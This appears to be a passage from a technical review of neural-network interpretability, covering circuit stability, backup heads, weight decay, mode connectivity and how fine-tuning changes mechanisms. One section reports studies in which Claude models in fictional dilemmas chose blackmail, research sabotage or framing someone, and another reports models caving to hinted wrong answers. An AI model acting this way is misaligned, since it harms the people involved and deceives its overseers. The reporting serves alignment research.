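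The prompts put the two names in either order and used 15 different wordings. In GPT-2, the circuits split cleanly into two groups by name order, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits split into more groups, divided by wording.

In GPT-2, much of the circuit was the same whether the right answer was the first or second name in the prompt, including a head that copies the right name to the output. But this head received very different signals in the two cases. When the answer was the second name, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that an automatic labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". That signal doesn't help when the answer is the first name, so the copying head relied on more general signals about sentence structure.

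A search that recorded only which heads took part could miss this difference. The difference is small in terms of the network's function, since the copying head does the same job in both cases, but how the model picks out the name depends on the prompt. Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one group could replace a circuit from the other, the test that changed the interpretation of the word-frequency circuits. A language model produced their labels, and they call the interpretations suggestive, not conclusive. Their method also does not trace what caused a feed-forward layer to send a signal.

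### Backup components

Some alternative paths appear only when researchers damage the network. Three attention heads in GPT-2 do most of the copying in indirect object identification. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from an average of 2.57, because eight other heads make up for the loss. Removing these backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

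*The Hydra Effect* (2023), an early paper on self-repair, describes it with a simple model. One component outputs u. A second outputs 0 while the first is working and u when it is not, so the total is u either way. Removing the second component from the intact network does not change the total, so an ordinary search would discard it as irrelevant.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each head, first in the intact network and then with the three main heads already removed. They rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranks a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method they tried that uses only the intact network. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the success rate fell to about 40%, so these backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage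 in general.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything switches on. They propose that an apparent backup responds to the main component's signal all the time, in proportion to its strength λ:

contribution = own + γλ

where λ is 1 in the intact network, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it is reversed. Suppose own is 2 and γ is −2. The component then contributes 0 in the intact network and 2 when the signal is gone, exactly like a dormant backup. Ablation compares only those two points. At half strength, however, this component contributes 1, while a backup that waits for a failure would still contribute 0.

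Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal's strength in steps while four language models judged statements true or false. Of the 81 parts that the signal could reach, 68 responded to it reliably. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of each part's range. In GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed such a line, and all seven opposed the main signal.

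On this account, much of what looks like a reserve path is part of the normal computation, and only the ablation makes it look separate. Three of the ten heads did not fit this account. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) gives mixed evidence from Pythia-410M. The backup response grew as researchers removed ten heads one at a time, as a graded response would. But blocking only the direct signal from those heads to the backups did not reproduce the response, so the backups must also respond to changes that reach them by other routes.

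### What a certified circuit guarantees

One response to unstable circuits is to keep only the stable parts. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with a mathematical guarantee. They delete each example from the dataset with probability p, run any circuit-discovery method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component that the method selects in more than a share τ of runs is certified as in the circuit, and one that it leaves out equally often is certified as out. The certified circuit omits all undecided components. With 99.9% confidence, no certified decision would change if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples, where

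r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For image classifiers, the default values of p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95 give a bound of 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one image. Raising p to 0.9 extends the guarantee to changes to five images, but each search then uses only a tenth of the data.

The certified circuits were also smaller. For indirect object identification in GPT-2, they matched the accuracy of ordinary circuits with 58% fewer connections. In an image classifier, circuits for single classes reached 95% accuracy, against 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. The image comparison is less impressive because the test for each class used only images of that class, so a circuit that called every image a crocodile would score 100% on crocodiles. On one set of difficult images, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%, so the circuits cannot be an accurate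 account of how the network processes those images.

The guarantee applies only to the description of the mechanism, so a certified circuit can omit components that the network uses. The network always uses both of the components that each add 2 to the right answer. If the discovery method always tests them in the same order, all 1,000 runs will keep the same one, and the certificate will exclude the other from the circuit. If the examples determine which one a run keeps and the runs split evenly, the certified circuit will omit both.

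A stable circuit can also combine two mechanisms. Most random subsets of an equal mixture of addition and box problems would contain both kinds, so the combined circuit that Rai and colleagues found might well pass certification. To learn whether it was one mechanism or two, researchers would have to test it on each kind of problem separately and compare it with the circuits found for each kind.

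## What chooses among solutions with equal loss

Separately trained networks often resemble one another more closely than an output loss requires, so something else in training must narrow the range of solutions. The starting weights, the optimiser, penalties such as weight decay, noise and the order of learning could all contribute. Most of these effects appear even in the network that computes w₂w₁x and learns to output 6x.

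### What the starting weights fix

Suppose the inputs have an average square of 1, and let the loss be half the squared error:

L = ½e², where e = w₂w₁ − 6

The slope of L is e·w₂ with respect to w₁ and e·w₁ with respect to w₂. In the limit of very small steps, known as gradient flow, the weights therefore change at the rates

dw₁/dt = −e·w₂ and dw₂/dt = −e·w₁

w₁² changes at the rate 2w₁ · dw₁/dt, which is −2e·w₁w₂. w₂² changes at the same rate, because 2w₂ · dw₂/dt is also −2e·w₁w₂. The difference w₁² − w₂² therefore keeps its starting value throughout training.

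A network that starts at (w₁, w₂) = (0.1, 5) has w₁² − w₂² = 0.01 − 25 = −24.99. Training keeps this difference fixed and ends when the product w₁w₂ is 6, near (1.17, 5.13). A network that starts at (5, 0.1) ends at the mirror image, near (5.13, 1.17). Longer training would not bring the two together, because both weights stop changing once the error is zero.

### Step size, optimiser and weight decay

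Real optimisers take finite steps. A gradient step of size η multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²e², so unless the steps are very large, each one brings the two weights slightly closer in size. If Adam's separate step sizes made both weights move at exactly the same speed, w₁ − w₂ would stay fixed instead of w₁² − w₂².

Weight decay adds a penalty of ½λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss. Under gradient flow, the difference in squares then shrinks at the rate 2λ, so with λ = 0.01 it halves about every 35 units of time. Here is where each kind of training ends from the same start, (0.1, 5):

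| Training | Final weights | w₁² + w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | (1.17, 5.13) | 27.7 |
| Both weights moving at equal speed | (1.01, 5.91) | 36.0 |
| Gradient descent, step size 0.05 | (1.21, 4.94) | 25.9 |
| Gradient descent, step size 0.1 | (2.43, 2.47) | 12.0 |
| Gradient flow with weight decay of 0.01 | (2.45, 2.45) | 12.0 |

With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent ends near equal weights without any penalty, because it cannot converge to a solution with very unequal weights. Near any solution, each step multiplies the error by about 1 − η(w₁² + w₂²). At (1.17, 5.13) this factor is −1.77, so the error grows and changes sign with every step. At equal weights the factor is −0.2, so the error shrinks.

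Weight decay makes the weights smaller but the network slightly less accurate, so it does not choose strictly among solutions with equal loss. The product of the final weights is 5.99 instead of 6. The starting weights also partly determine the solution, since (−2.45, −2.45) is just as small as (2.45, 2.45).

### What small weights and noise determine

In larger linear networks, small weights determine the representation as well as the balance between layers. The full set of optimal solutions contains a matrix Q that can stretch the hidden activity in almost any way, plus several free terms. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions with the smallest total squared weights all have the form

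W₁ = R√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Rᵀ

where the columns of R are perpendicular and have length 1. The free terms have vanished, and R can rotate or reflect the hidden activity but not stretch it. The dot product between the activities for any two inputs is then the same in every such solution, and the training data alone determine it. The solution whose hidden activities form an elephant is not among them.

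Noise in the weights has a similar effect, but noise in the inputs does not. Take a network with w₂w₁ = 6 and add independent noise of variance σ² to each weight. On average, the loss rises by

½σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + ½σ⁴

With noise of σ = 0.1 in the weights, the loss rises by 0.139 at (1.17, 5.13) but only 0.060 at equal weights. Noise in the input shifts the output by six times as much, so the loss rises by 18σ² whichever pair of weights the network has.

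Braun and colleagues prove the general versions. The loss added by input noise and the error on new data both depend only on the product W₂W₁. Robustness to input noise can therefore favour one function over another, but not one representation of the same function over another. The loss added by weight noise depends on the total squared hidden activity plus the total squared output weights, and all solutions that minimise it have the same similarities between their hidden representations of the inputs.

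The solutions most robust to weight noise are also those with the smallest weights when the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but otherwise the two can differ. In a task where a network learns each item's place in a hierarchy, the similarities between item representations follow the hierarchy in the most robust solutions. In the solutions with the smallest weights, they also reflect similarities among the inputs. Selecting for robustness and selecting for small weights can therefore each determine the representation, but with different results.

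Braun and colleagues also took eight ReLU digit classifiers and rescaled units, duplicated them, or added useless ones, without changing the functions the networks computed. Weight noise damaged the altered networks more than the originals, though duplicated units were affected less because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. The experiment shows which networks tolerate noise, but it does not show that training finds those networks.

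Starting with small weights is one way to reach the solutions with the smallest weights. The calculation for w₁ and w₂ also works for matrices, where gradient flow conserves W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂. If all the weights start close to zero, this difference stays close to zero, and a linear network that reaches an optimal solution ends near one with the smallest weights.

### How weight decay can add redundancy

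Small weights do not always mean a simpler mechanism. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers on addition mod 53 with weight decay, and all had generalised by epoch 800 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). At epoch 900, Schiffman split each network into two copies and trained one with weight decay and one without, until epoch 20,000. The core grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50 with weight decay, but stayed compact without it.

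The number of dimensions that were enough to do the task hardly changed, but the number Schiffman had to remove before accuracy fell to chance grew, so the network had come to encode the answer more redundantly. The late measurements are rough. With 53 possible answers, the method can find at most 53 meaningful directions, but 30% of the cores measured after epoch 7,000 were larger than that.

The extra dimensions came from extra circles. Addition mod 53 allows 26 circles, and the networks with continued weight decay ended up using nearly all of them. Schiffman's explanation starts from the fact that once the task loss is close to zero, weight decay dominates the updates. Suppose two circles are equally useful, and a correct answer requires their strengths to add up to 1. If squared weights grow with the square of a circle's strength, one circle costs 1² = 1, while two at half strength cost

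½² + ½² = ½

Splitting the work between them halves the squared norm, and splitting it among 26 equal circles would cut it to 1/26.

The weak point is the assumption that splitting a path into parallel paths reduces the sum of squared weights. In the network w₂w₁x, one path of strength 6 requires a sum of at least 12, and two parallel paths of strength 3 require at least 6 each, so the minimum total is still 12. With three layers, splitting increases the minimum from about 9.9 to 12.5.

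Unlike identical paths, circles differ in which wrong answers they place close to the right one, so dividing strength among several circles has an advantage. If the weight-decay penalty is proportional to total strength, as in the two-layer case, dividing the strength does not change the penalty. One circle of strength 1 puts the right answer ahead of the closest wrong one by only 0.007. Dividing that strength equally among all 26 circles puts it ahead of every wrong answer by 1.02. No other division gives as large a lead over the closest wrong answer, because the average lead over the 52 wrong answers is always 53/52. Weight decay could therefore favour many circles even if Schiffman's assumption about the penalty is wrong. A transformer's penalty may fit neither formula, since its signals pass through several layers.

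Redundancy may also help determine when a network switches from a memorised table to a rule. Schiffman's theory predicts a shorter delay between fitting the training data and generalising when weight decay is stronger or more circles are available. The delay fell almost in inverse proportion to weight decay, and it also fell as the modulus rose from 31 to 101. Because a larger modulus also means more training examples, Schiffman enlarged the dataset while keeping the modulus at 31. The delay stayed within about a third of the value predicted for that modulus, which suggests that the extra examples did not cause the earlier drop.

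### Whether added redundancy fits with agreement between runs

Bali and colleagues found that weight decay made attention heads more alike across runs. That seems to conflict with Schiffman's result, since a more redundant network has more ways to do the same task.

The two studies' results may be compatible if runs become more alike as each uses more of a limited set of options, though this is an inference and not a finding of either study. Two runs that each pick 5 of the 26 circles at random share about one on average, while two runs that each use 24 must share at least 22. Schiffman's networks used different circles when they first generalised and later approached the full set, as this explanation requires. Comparing the circles in many runs, with and without weight decay, would test the explanation directly.

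The account applies less clearly to language models, where nobody has identified a short list of interchangeable options like the 26 circles. The balancing of w₁ and w₂ does not explain the result either, because shifting scale between the query and key matrices, which together set an attention pattern, leaves the pattern unchanged.

Bali and colleagues favour an explanation based on weight size. Layers with larger query weights tended to have less stable heads, and training with weight decay reduced the size of the heads' outputs. Large query weights can make attention more extreme, which might turn small differences between runs into large differences in attention patterns, though this is also an inference. The optimiser had no major effect on the similarity of the residual stream, so weight decay may have changed how computation is divided among the heads more than it changed their combined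 output.

### Room around a solution

Robustness to weight noise means that a solution's neighbours also perform well. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how much probability a Bayesian learner gives to such solutions. Around each solution, the theory considers the region where the loss is within a small amount ε of the solution's own. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

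volume ∝ ε^λ

where λ now stands for the learning coefficient, not the strength of weight decay. A smaller λ means more room. If the loss near a solution is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, w₂ is free, and the region is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is ½. For ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of 0.0003, while a strip one unit long has an area of 0.02.

With n training examples, the region around a solution with average loss L receives a probability roughly proportional to

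e^(−nL) · n^(−λ)

When two solutions have equal loss, only the second factor affects their relative probability. With 10,000 examples, a solution whose λ is lower by 1 is about 10,000 times as probable. A lower λ can also outweigh a slightly higher loss until the number of examples grows large enough. For example, a solution whose λ is lower by 40 but whose loss is higher by 0.001 remains more probable until there are about 530,000 examples.

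For the network w₂w₁x, λ is ½ at every solution. The region is about 1.5 times as wide around equal weights as around (1.17, 5.13), but that advantage does not grow with more data. For modular addition, λ can differ much more between a stored table and a shared rule. Each independent change to the predictions adds ½ to λ. For p = 5, Lžičař counts 100 such changes for the table and 4 for the rule, so λ is 50 for the table and 2 for the rule. The rule loses the advantage of its lower λ if small changes to its weights can still alter each pair's scores separately.

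Gradient descent may not favor the same solutions as a Bayesian learner, but researchers can measure how freely a trained network's weights can change without much effect on its outputs. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) ranked directions in weight space by how strongly a small step along each one changes a network's outputs. They then rebuilt the network from only the top-ranked directions and counted how many it needed to reach a chosen level of performance. In one experiment, networks of different widths learned to imitate a fixed teacher network. Until a network was as wide as the teacher, each added neuron raised the count by 10.8 directions. Beyond that width, each added neuron raised it by only 1.7, despite adding 21 parameters.

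Most of the added parameters therefore enlarged the room around the solution. On handwritten digits, however, the count kept growing roughly in proportion to the size of the network, while remaining a small fraction of the parameters. Matveev and colleagues also found much less redundancy when they removed individual weights or neurons, because the unneeded directions combine weights from across the network. Their method examines only the neighbourhood of a finished network, so it cannot show whether training reached that solution because of the room around it.

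### Two histories of the same picture

The course of training can also affect the mechanism. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that when an ability is about to emerge, runs with different seeds fall into clusters that generalise differently and have different mechanisms. The seed sets the starting weights and often the order of the data, so small early differences can lead to different final mechanisms.

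*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks with much more distinct histories. It uses networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would produce the next generation. A small network generated each picture by taking the position of a pixel and returning its colour. Because every input is a position, researchers can also display each hidden unit's activity as a picture.

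Kumar and colleagues chose evolved networks that draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They rewrote each as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation, then trained the same architecture from new random weights by gradient descent to reproduce the picture. The evolved and trained networks drew nearly identical pictures but had very different hidden activity. In the evolved skull network, left–right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, whereas in the trained one it appeared only at the output.

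Changing single weights gave similar results. In the evolved network, some of these changes made the skull wink or altered the height of its mouth, while in the trained network they only distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation, fractured because separate parts of the network handle what could be one concept, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. They attribute the difference mainly to the order of learning. Symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors long before anything like a skull did, and later generations built on it.

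The comparison does not isolate that cause, because the two procedures differed in much more than order. Evolution started from small networks and added parts over time. Visitors chose among whole pictures and may have liked symmetrical ones, whereas the pixel loss did not reward symmetry inside the network. The experiment also covered only three pictures and small feedforward networks. Kumar and colleagues did rule out some simpler explanations, since the disorder remained in networks with only ReLU units and when they viewed the activity along different axes. They also cite earlier work in which evolving networks towards a fixed target picture produced bloated networks, which suggests that not having a fixed goal may matter more than using evolution instead of gradient descent.

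The evolved networks were also sparsely wired, while the trained ones could use every connection in the layered architecture. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept an evolved network's sparse wiring, gave it new random weights and trained it with Adam. Some of the resulting hidden features were symmetrical, but the network did not recover the original's full organisation.

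Do and colleagues got similar features by taking a dense trained network, then repeatedly removing near-duplicate units and retraining, which cut it from 5,477 weights to 343. Three standard pruning methods did not produce such features at the same size. Depth also mattered, since for each picture the share of weights that could change without making the object unrecognisable peaked at a particular number of layers. The exact scores deserve some caution because a vision-language model judged whether the object was still recognisable. Still, the differences between wirings suggest that architecture explains part of the contrast Kumar and colleagues found.

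Gradient descent can also produce more regular features when the training objective rewards them. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a network to draw the butterfly while penalising hidden activity that a second network could not easily compress. The picture was nearly identical to one from ordinary training, but the hidden activity followed the butterfly's symmetry more closely. The original comparison, which shares two authors with this paper, had attributed irregular features only to the conventional use of gradient descent, with a fixed architecture and a single target.

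## Whether hidden differences show up in later behaviour

The evolved and trained skull networks of Kumar and colleagues drew almost the same picture, but changing a weight revealed how differently they worked. Someone who sees only outputs could notice such a difference when the network receives inputs unlike its training data or when developers train it further.

A loss cannot distinguish between two rules that give the same outputs on every training input. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of transformers on synthetic tasks where several rules are perfectly accurate on in-distribution inputs but give different answers on others. The networks' attention patterns on in-distribution inputs predicted which rule each network would follow on out-of-distribution inputs. But ablations showed that some of these patterns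 suppressed the rule they predicted, so an internal difference can predict behaviour without causing it. The recurrent networks of Huang and colleagues also behaved differently from one another on longer trials after reaching the same training loss.

### Mechanisms defined by what a network ignores

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues define a mechanism by the input changes that leave a network's performance intact. They treat an image as a combination of independent attributes, such as the object's shape and the background, and change one attribute at a time. A network is invariant to a change if its average loss stays the same. Two networks have similar mechanisms if they are invariant to the same changes.

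Suppose one network recognises cows by their shape and another by the grass around them. Both do well on photographs of cows in fields. Moving the cows to a beach raises only the second network's loss, so the two have different mechanisms.

This definition is coarser than the ones used for circuits and algorithms, because it depends only on the outputs for altered inputs. A complete table for modular addition and a rule that gives the same answers would count as one mechanism. The definition also guarantees that networks with dissimilar mechanisms perform differently on some altered input. It is still unknown whether the difference can be detected before the networks receive such an input.

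### Straight paths between two networks

Lubana and colleagues looked for a sign in the weights. Given two networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂, they examined the networks on the straight line between them:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, for t from 0 to 1

The two are linearly connected if the loss along this line never rises above a linear interpolation between the losses at its ends. Any such rise is called a barrier.

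To produce networks with different mechanisms, Lubana and colleagues added a box of 3 × 3 pixels to the CIFAR-10 photographs, with its position indicating the correct class. Networks trained with enough of these boxes relied on them, while networks trained without boxes ignored them. Every straight line between the two kinds of network crossed a barrier of high loss, even after the researchers reordered the units to match as well as possible, but curved paths of low loss did exist. The researchers conjecture that if no straight low-loss path connects two networks, even after accounting for symmetries, the networks must have different mechanisms. They prove this only for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data.

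The reverse does not hold, because a straight path of equally accurate networks can join two that use different inputs. Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data, and the target is their common value. A network that outputs x₁ fits the training data perfectly, as does one that outputs x₂ and every weighted average of the two, such as ½x₁ + ½x₂. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception for linear systems.

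The choice of which symmetries to correct for also matters. In the network w₂w₁x with target 6x, the settings (1, 6) and (6, 1) compute the same function, but their midpoint, (3.5, 3.5), gives 12.25x. Reordering hidden units cannot remove this barrier, because there is only one, but rescaling the weights can. Lubana and colleagues corrected for reordering and argued that other symmetries are unlikely to matter for networks that gradient descent finds. That argument is harder to rely on for transformers, because their attention layers allow many more equivalent settings. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) examines those equivalences and how they bear on linear connectivity.

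Later work gives more reasons to be cautious about interpreting a barrier. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that straight low-loss paths usually appear only between networks that shared early training or whose units have been aligned. A barrier between two independent runs is therefore normal. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) derives further theoretical cases where linear connectivity fails, though it also cites evidence that language models without a straight low-loss path between them generalise by different strategies.

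A flat path is also ambiguous, because low loss along it does not guarantee that the networks on it compute the same function. *Flat oceans* (2026) measures the two separately. It trains two copies of one checkpoint further on differently ordered data, then tracks both the loss along the line between them and how far the outputs along that line differ from those at the ends. Even these measurements would miss the difference between x₁ and x₂ if the two were also equal in the evaluation data.

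### Why fine-tuning can leave a cue in place

Developers who discover that a network relies on a misleading cue often fine-tune it on data without the cue. Lubana and colleagues tested this by training networks on images with a box as the cue, then fine-tuning them for 100 epochs on images without it. With a small or medium learning rate (the size of the training steps), the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original network on images with boxes, and it responded to altered images in much the same way. With a large rate, a barrier appeared between the two networks and the fine-tuned one stopped relying on the box. But large steps are likely to damage useful features, which defeats the purpose of starting from a trained network.

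Much of this happens because clean images contain no boxes, so the fine-tuning loss does not depend on how the network responds to one. If only some of the original images had boxes, the network also had to learn to recognise objects, so it could already do fairly well on clean images without unlearning anything. But networks trained with a reliable box in every original image had learned nothing useful about the objects. Fine-tuning had to build a new mechanism, and their response to the box changed even at small learning rates.

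Lubana and colleagues' alternative, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), adds two terms to the usual loss on clean images:

L = L_clean + L_barrier + L_invariance / K

where K is the number of classes. For L_barrier, the method picks a random point on the line between the current weights and the original ones, usually near the middle, and pushes the loss on images *with* the cue towards 1 at that point. A loss of 1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.37 for the right answer. The term drives the network away from weights that are linearly connected to the original. L_invariance then reduces the gap between a class's average activity on images with the cue and on images without it, in the layer before the output. CBFT is therefore not purely output-level training, since part of its loss acts on internal activity.

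The table compares CBFT with ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate, using 2,500 clean images. The first column gives the percentage of original training images that had a cue. In Dominoes, the cue is a picture of clothing attached to each photograph. For the last column, the researchers replaced the main image but kept the cue, so a high score means the network follows the cue.

| Data and method | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Random image |
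|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (60%), ordinary | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (60%), CBFT | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |
| Dominoes (60%), ordinary | 77.4 | 96.8 | 43.8 | 56.1 |
| Dominoes (60%), CBFT | 72.0 | 64.9 | 67.5 | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (60%), ordinary | 44.4 | 99.2 | 12.8 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (60%), CBFT | 42.7 | 65.0 | 36.4 | 14.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (90%), ordinary | 25.2 | 79.2 | 9.8 | 57.9 |
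| CIFAR-100 (90%), CBFT | 28.5 | 72.9 | 23.2 | 46.0 |

On clean CIFAR-10 images, the two methods differ by less than two points in accuracy. A developer who tested only on such images would prefer the ordinary network, which classifies less than a quarter of images correctly when the box is in a random place. CBFT nearly eliminated the network's reliance on the box in CIFAR-10, but it did not do the same for the cue in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and a cue that combines colour and position. With cues on 90% of the original images, the CBFT network still followed the cue 46% of the time when the image did not match it, compared with 1% for guessing.

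CBFT also requires developers to know about the cue and to have examples with and without it. If they can edit the images, they can more simply put the cue in random places during fine-tuning, so that relying on the cue raises the ordinary output loss.

### What fine-tuning changes inside

In the experiments with boxes, the evidence for a change of mechanism comes from outputs. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, instead looked inside language models at successive stages of training. They studied caving, where a model that would answer a multiple-choice question correctly switches to a wrong option because of a hint in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". In three of five models, resetting eight attention heads to the values they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of these switches. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

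These heads apparently formed during pretraining. When Gupta and colleagues copied the pretrained model's query and output weights for the heads into the fine-tuned model, caving barely changed. Most pretrained models also caved when given the questions as plain text. This doesn't show up in the usual comparison because it uses a chat format, in which four of the six pretrained models could barely answer the questions even without a hint.

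Very little training was enough to make the heads affect the model's answers in chat format. After fine-tuning on about 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained a hint, Llama-3.1-8B caved at least as often as a version fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight heads identified earlier in Meta's own fine-tuned version of the model reversed 54% to 73% of the answer switches. Without any fine-tuning, adding eight turns of ordinary dialogue to the prompt raised caving from 22% to 69% on questions where a fine-tuned model caves. The mechanism was largely present before fine-tuning, and both training and context changed when it operated.

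Later training also changed how strongly hints affected the answer. In two of the training pipelines, the final stage was reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check, and the effect of hints grew across this stage in 12 of 13 comparisons. Gupta and colleagues then swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the models from before and after this stage. For suggested answers, the swap moved each model's response 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. The first control in one pipeline failed because random sets of layers had a similar effect when they included the layer with an important head. New random sets that avoided the relevant layers all moved the response by less than 30%.

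For this behaviour, output-level training mostly adjusted an existing mechanism. The evidence does not rule out new mechanisms elsewhere, because the weight copies covered only part of each head and the copied heads still received their input from fine-tuned layers. Outside multiple choice, the same heads had only a modest role. Gupta and colleagues say that earlier studies often found that fine-tuning strengthens, wraps or bypasses mechanisms the model already had. A larger change of task may alter the mechanisms more. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the mechanism shifts when post-training converts a model that writes from left to right into one that fills in hidden words.

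The size of an internal change is a poor guide to its importance. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that the layers whose activity changed most during fine-tuning were largely unrelated to the layers containing the most important components for the task. Using a similarity score such as CKA to compare layers before and after fine-tuning could therefore lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about which layers matter.

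Subtraction cannot distinguish a new mechanism from a stronger old one either. *TuCo* (2025) feeds the same input to a layer of the pretrained model and the corresponding layer of the fine-tuned model, then subtracts one output from the other. If the pretrained layer adds 2 to a score and the fine-tuned layer adds 3, the difference is 1. A new circuit could have added that 1, or an old circuit could have become 50% stronger.

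### Training on the test and training on advice

Much larger models show a similar contrast between narrow and broad change in their behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In each dilemma, the model has a goal and an opportunity to reach it by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such opportunities 22% of the time.

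Fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which it behaved well reduced the rate of bad behaviour only to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses, with 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%. The researchers achieved the same result with just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The quality of the advice mattered, since the rate was 19% when they left out a step in which Claude rewrote the replies to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave.

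The two kinds of training differed more on separate tests. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in held-out automated audits, while the model trained on advice had the lowest overall misbehaviour score in an older version of those audits. Kutasov and colleagues also cite Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

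Several internal explanations fit these behavioural results. Test-like training might have taught the model to recognise certain scenarios and refuse, without changing its conduct elsewhere, much as fine-tuning on clean images did not change the response to boxes. It might instead have weakened a general tendency, but too little for the audits to detect. Training on advice might have strengthened ethical considerations that the model uses both when it advises and when it acts, or changed the character that it plays. Kutasov and colleagues favour explanations of this last sort for some of their methods, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully explain the mechanisms behind several findings. To choose between the explanations, researchers would have to intervene inside the models before and after each kind of training, as Gupta and colleagues did for hints.

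How a model generalises also depends on what came earlier or later in training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about the values they should have, then fine-tuned them identically. The models generalised to different values depending on the documents. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of a different set of documents mostly disappeared after the model learned to reason at length, and never carried over to realistic chat and agent tests. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes of Anthropic's own models that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

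### Differences that no input can reveal

Many internal differences never affect behaviour. For example, networks that differ only in the order or scale of their units give the same output for every input, including out-of-distribution ones. The rotations McCann found between runs of a language model may be mostly of this kind, although they matched the runs' activations only approximately.

Some internal differences between networks don't change their outputs on any input but still affect what happens when training resumes. For example, two linear networks, each with two inputs and two hidden units, can both output x₁ + x₂. In the first, the shared network, one hidden unit adds the inputs and passes on the sum, and the other unit's weights are all zero. In the second, the separate network, each hidden unit passes on a different input. All nonzero weights in both networks are 1.

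Both networks are then fine-tuned by gradient flow on examples where x₂ is always 0 and the target is 2x₁. In the separate network, most of the growth is on the path that already carries x₁. The other hidden unit also begins to respond to x₁, which raises its outgoing weight slightly, so the network ends with 2x₁ + 1.04x₂. In the shared network, the weight from x₁ and the outgoing weight both grow to √2. The outgoing weight also multiplies x₂, so this network ends with 2x₁ + 1.41x₂. The networks started with the same function and had the same fine-tuning, but their outputs now differ whenever x₂ is not zero. Lžičař's table and rule for modular addition differ in a similar way, because an edit for one pair of numbers changes the results for the others only in the rule.

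Even rescaling the weights can temporarily affect later learning. If the target for w₂w₁x changes from 6x to 7x, a network with weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 6) initially learns about three times as fast as one with weights (2.45, 2.45), because the rate is proportional to w₁² + w₂². With small enough steps, both networks end at 7x.

| Difference between the networks | Outputs on training inputs | Outputs on other inputs | After the same further training |
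|---|---|---|---|
| Order of units | Same | Same | Same |
| Scale of units | Same | Same | Can differ, at least for a time |
| Shared or separate paths for one function | Same | Same | Can differ lastingly |
| Reliance on a cue or on the object | Nearly the same | Different when the two conflict | Can differ lastingly |

### How to tell which differences matter

The first step is to check whether the two networks differ only by a symmetry of their architecture, such as reordering and rescaling units or the corresponding changes to attention layers. If such a transformation turns one network's weights into the other's, the networks give the same output on every input. A flexible map fitted to the activations is not enough to show this, because it can make unrelated networks appear to match.

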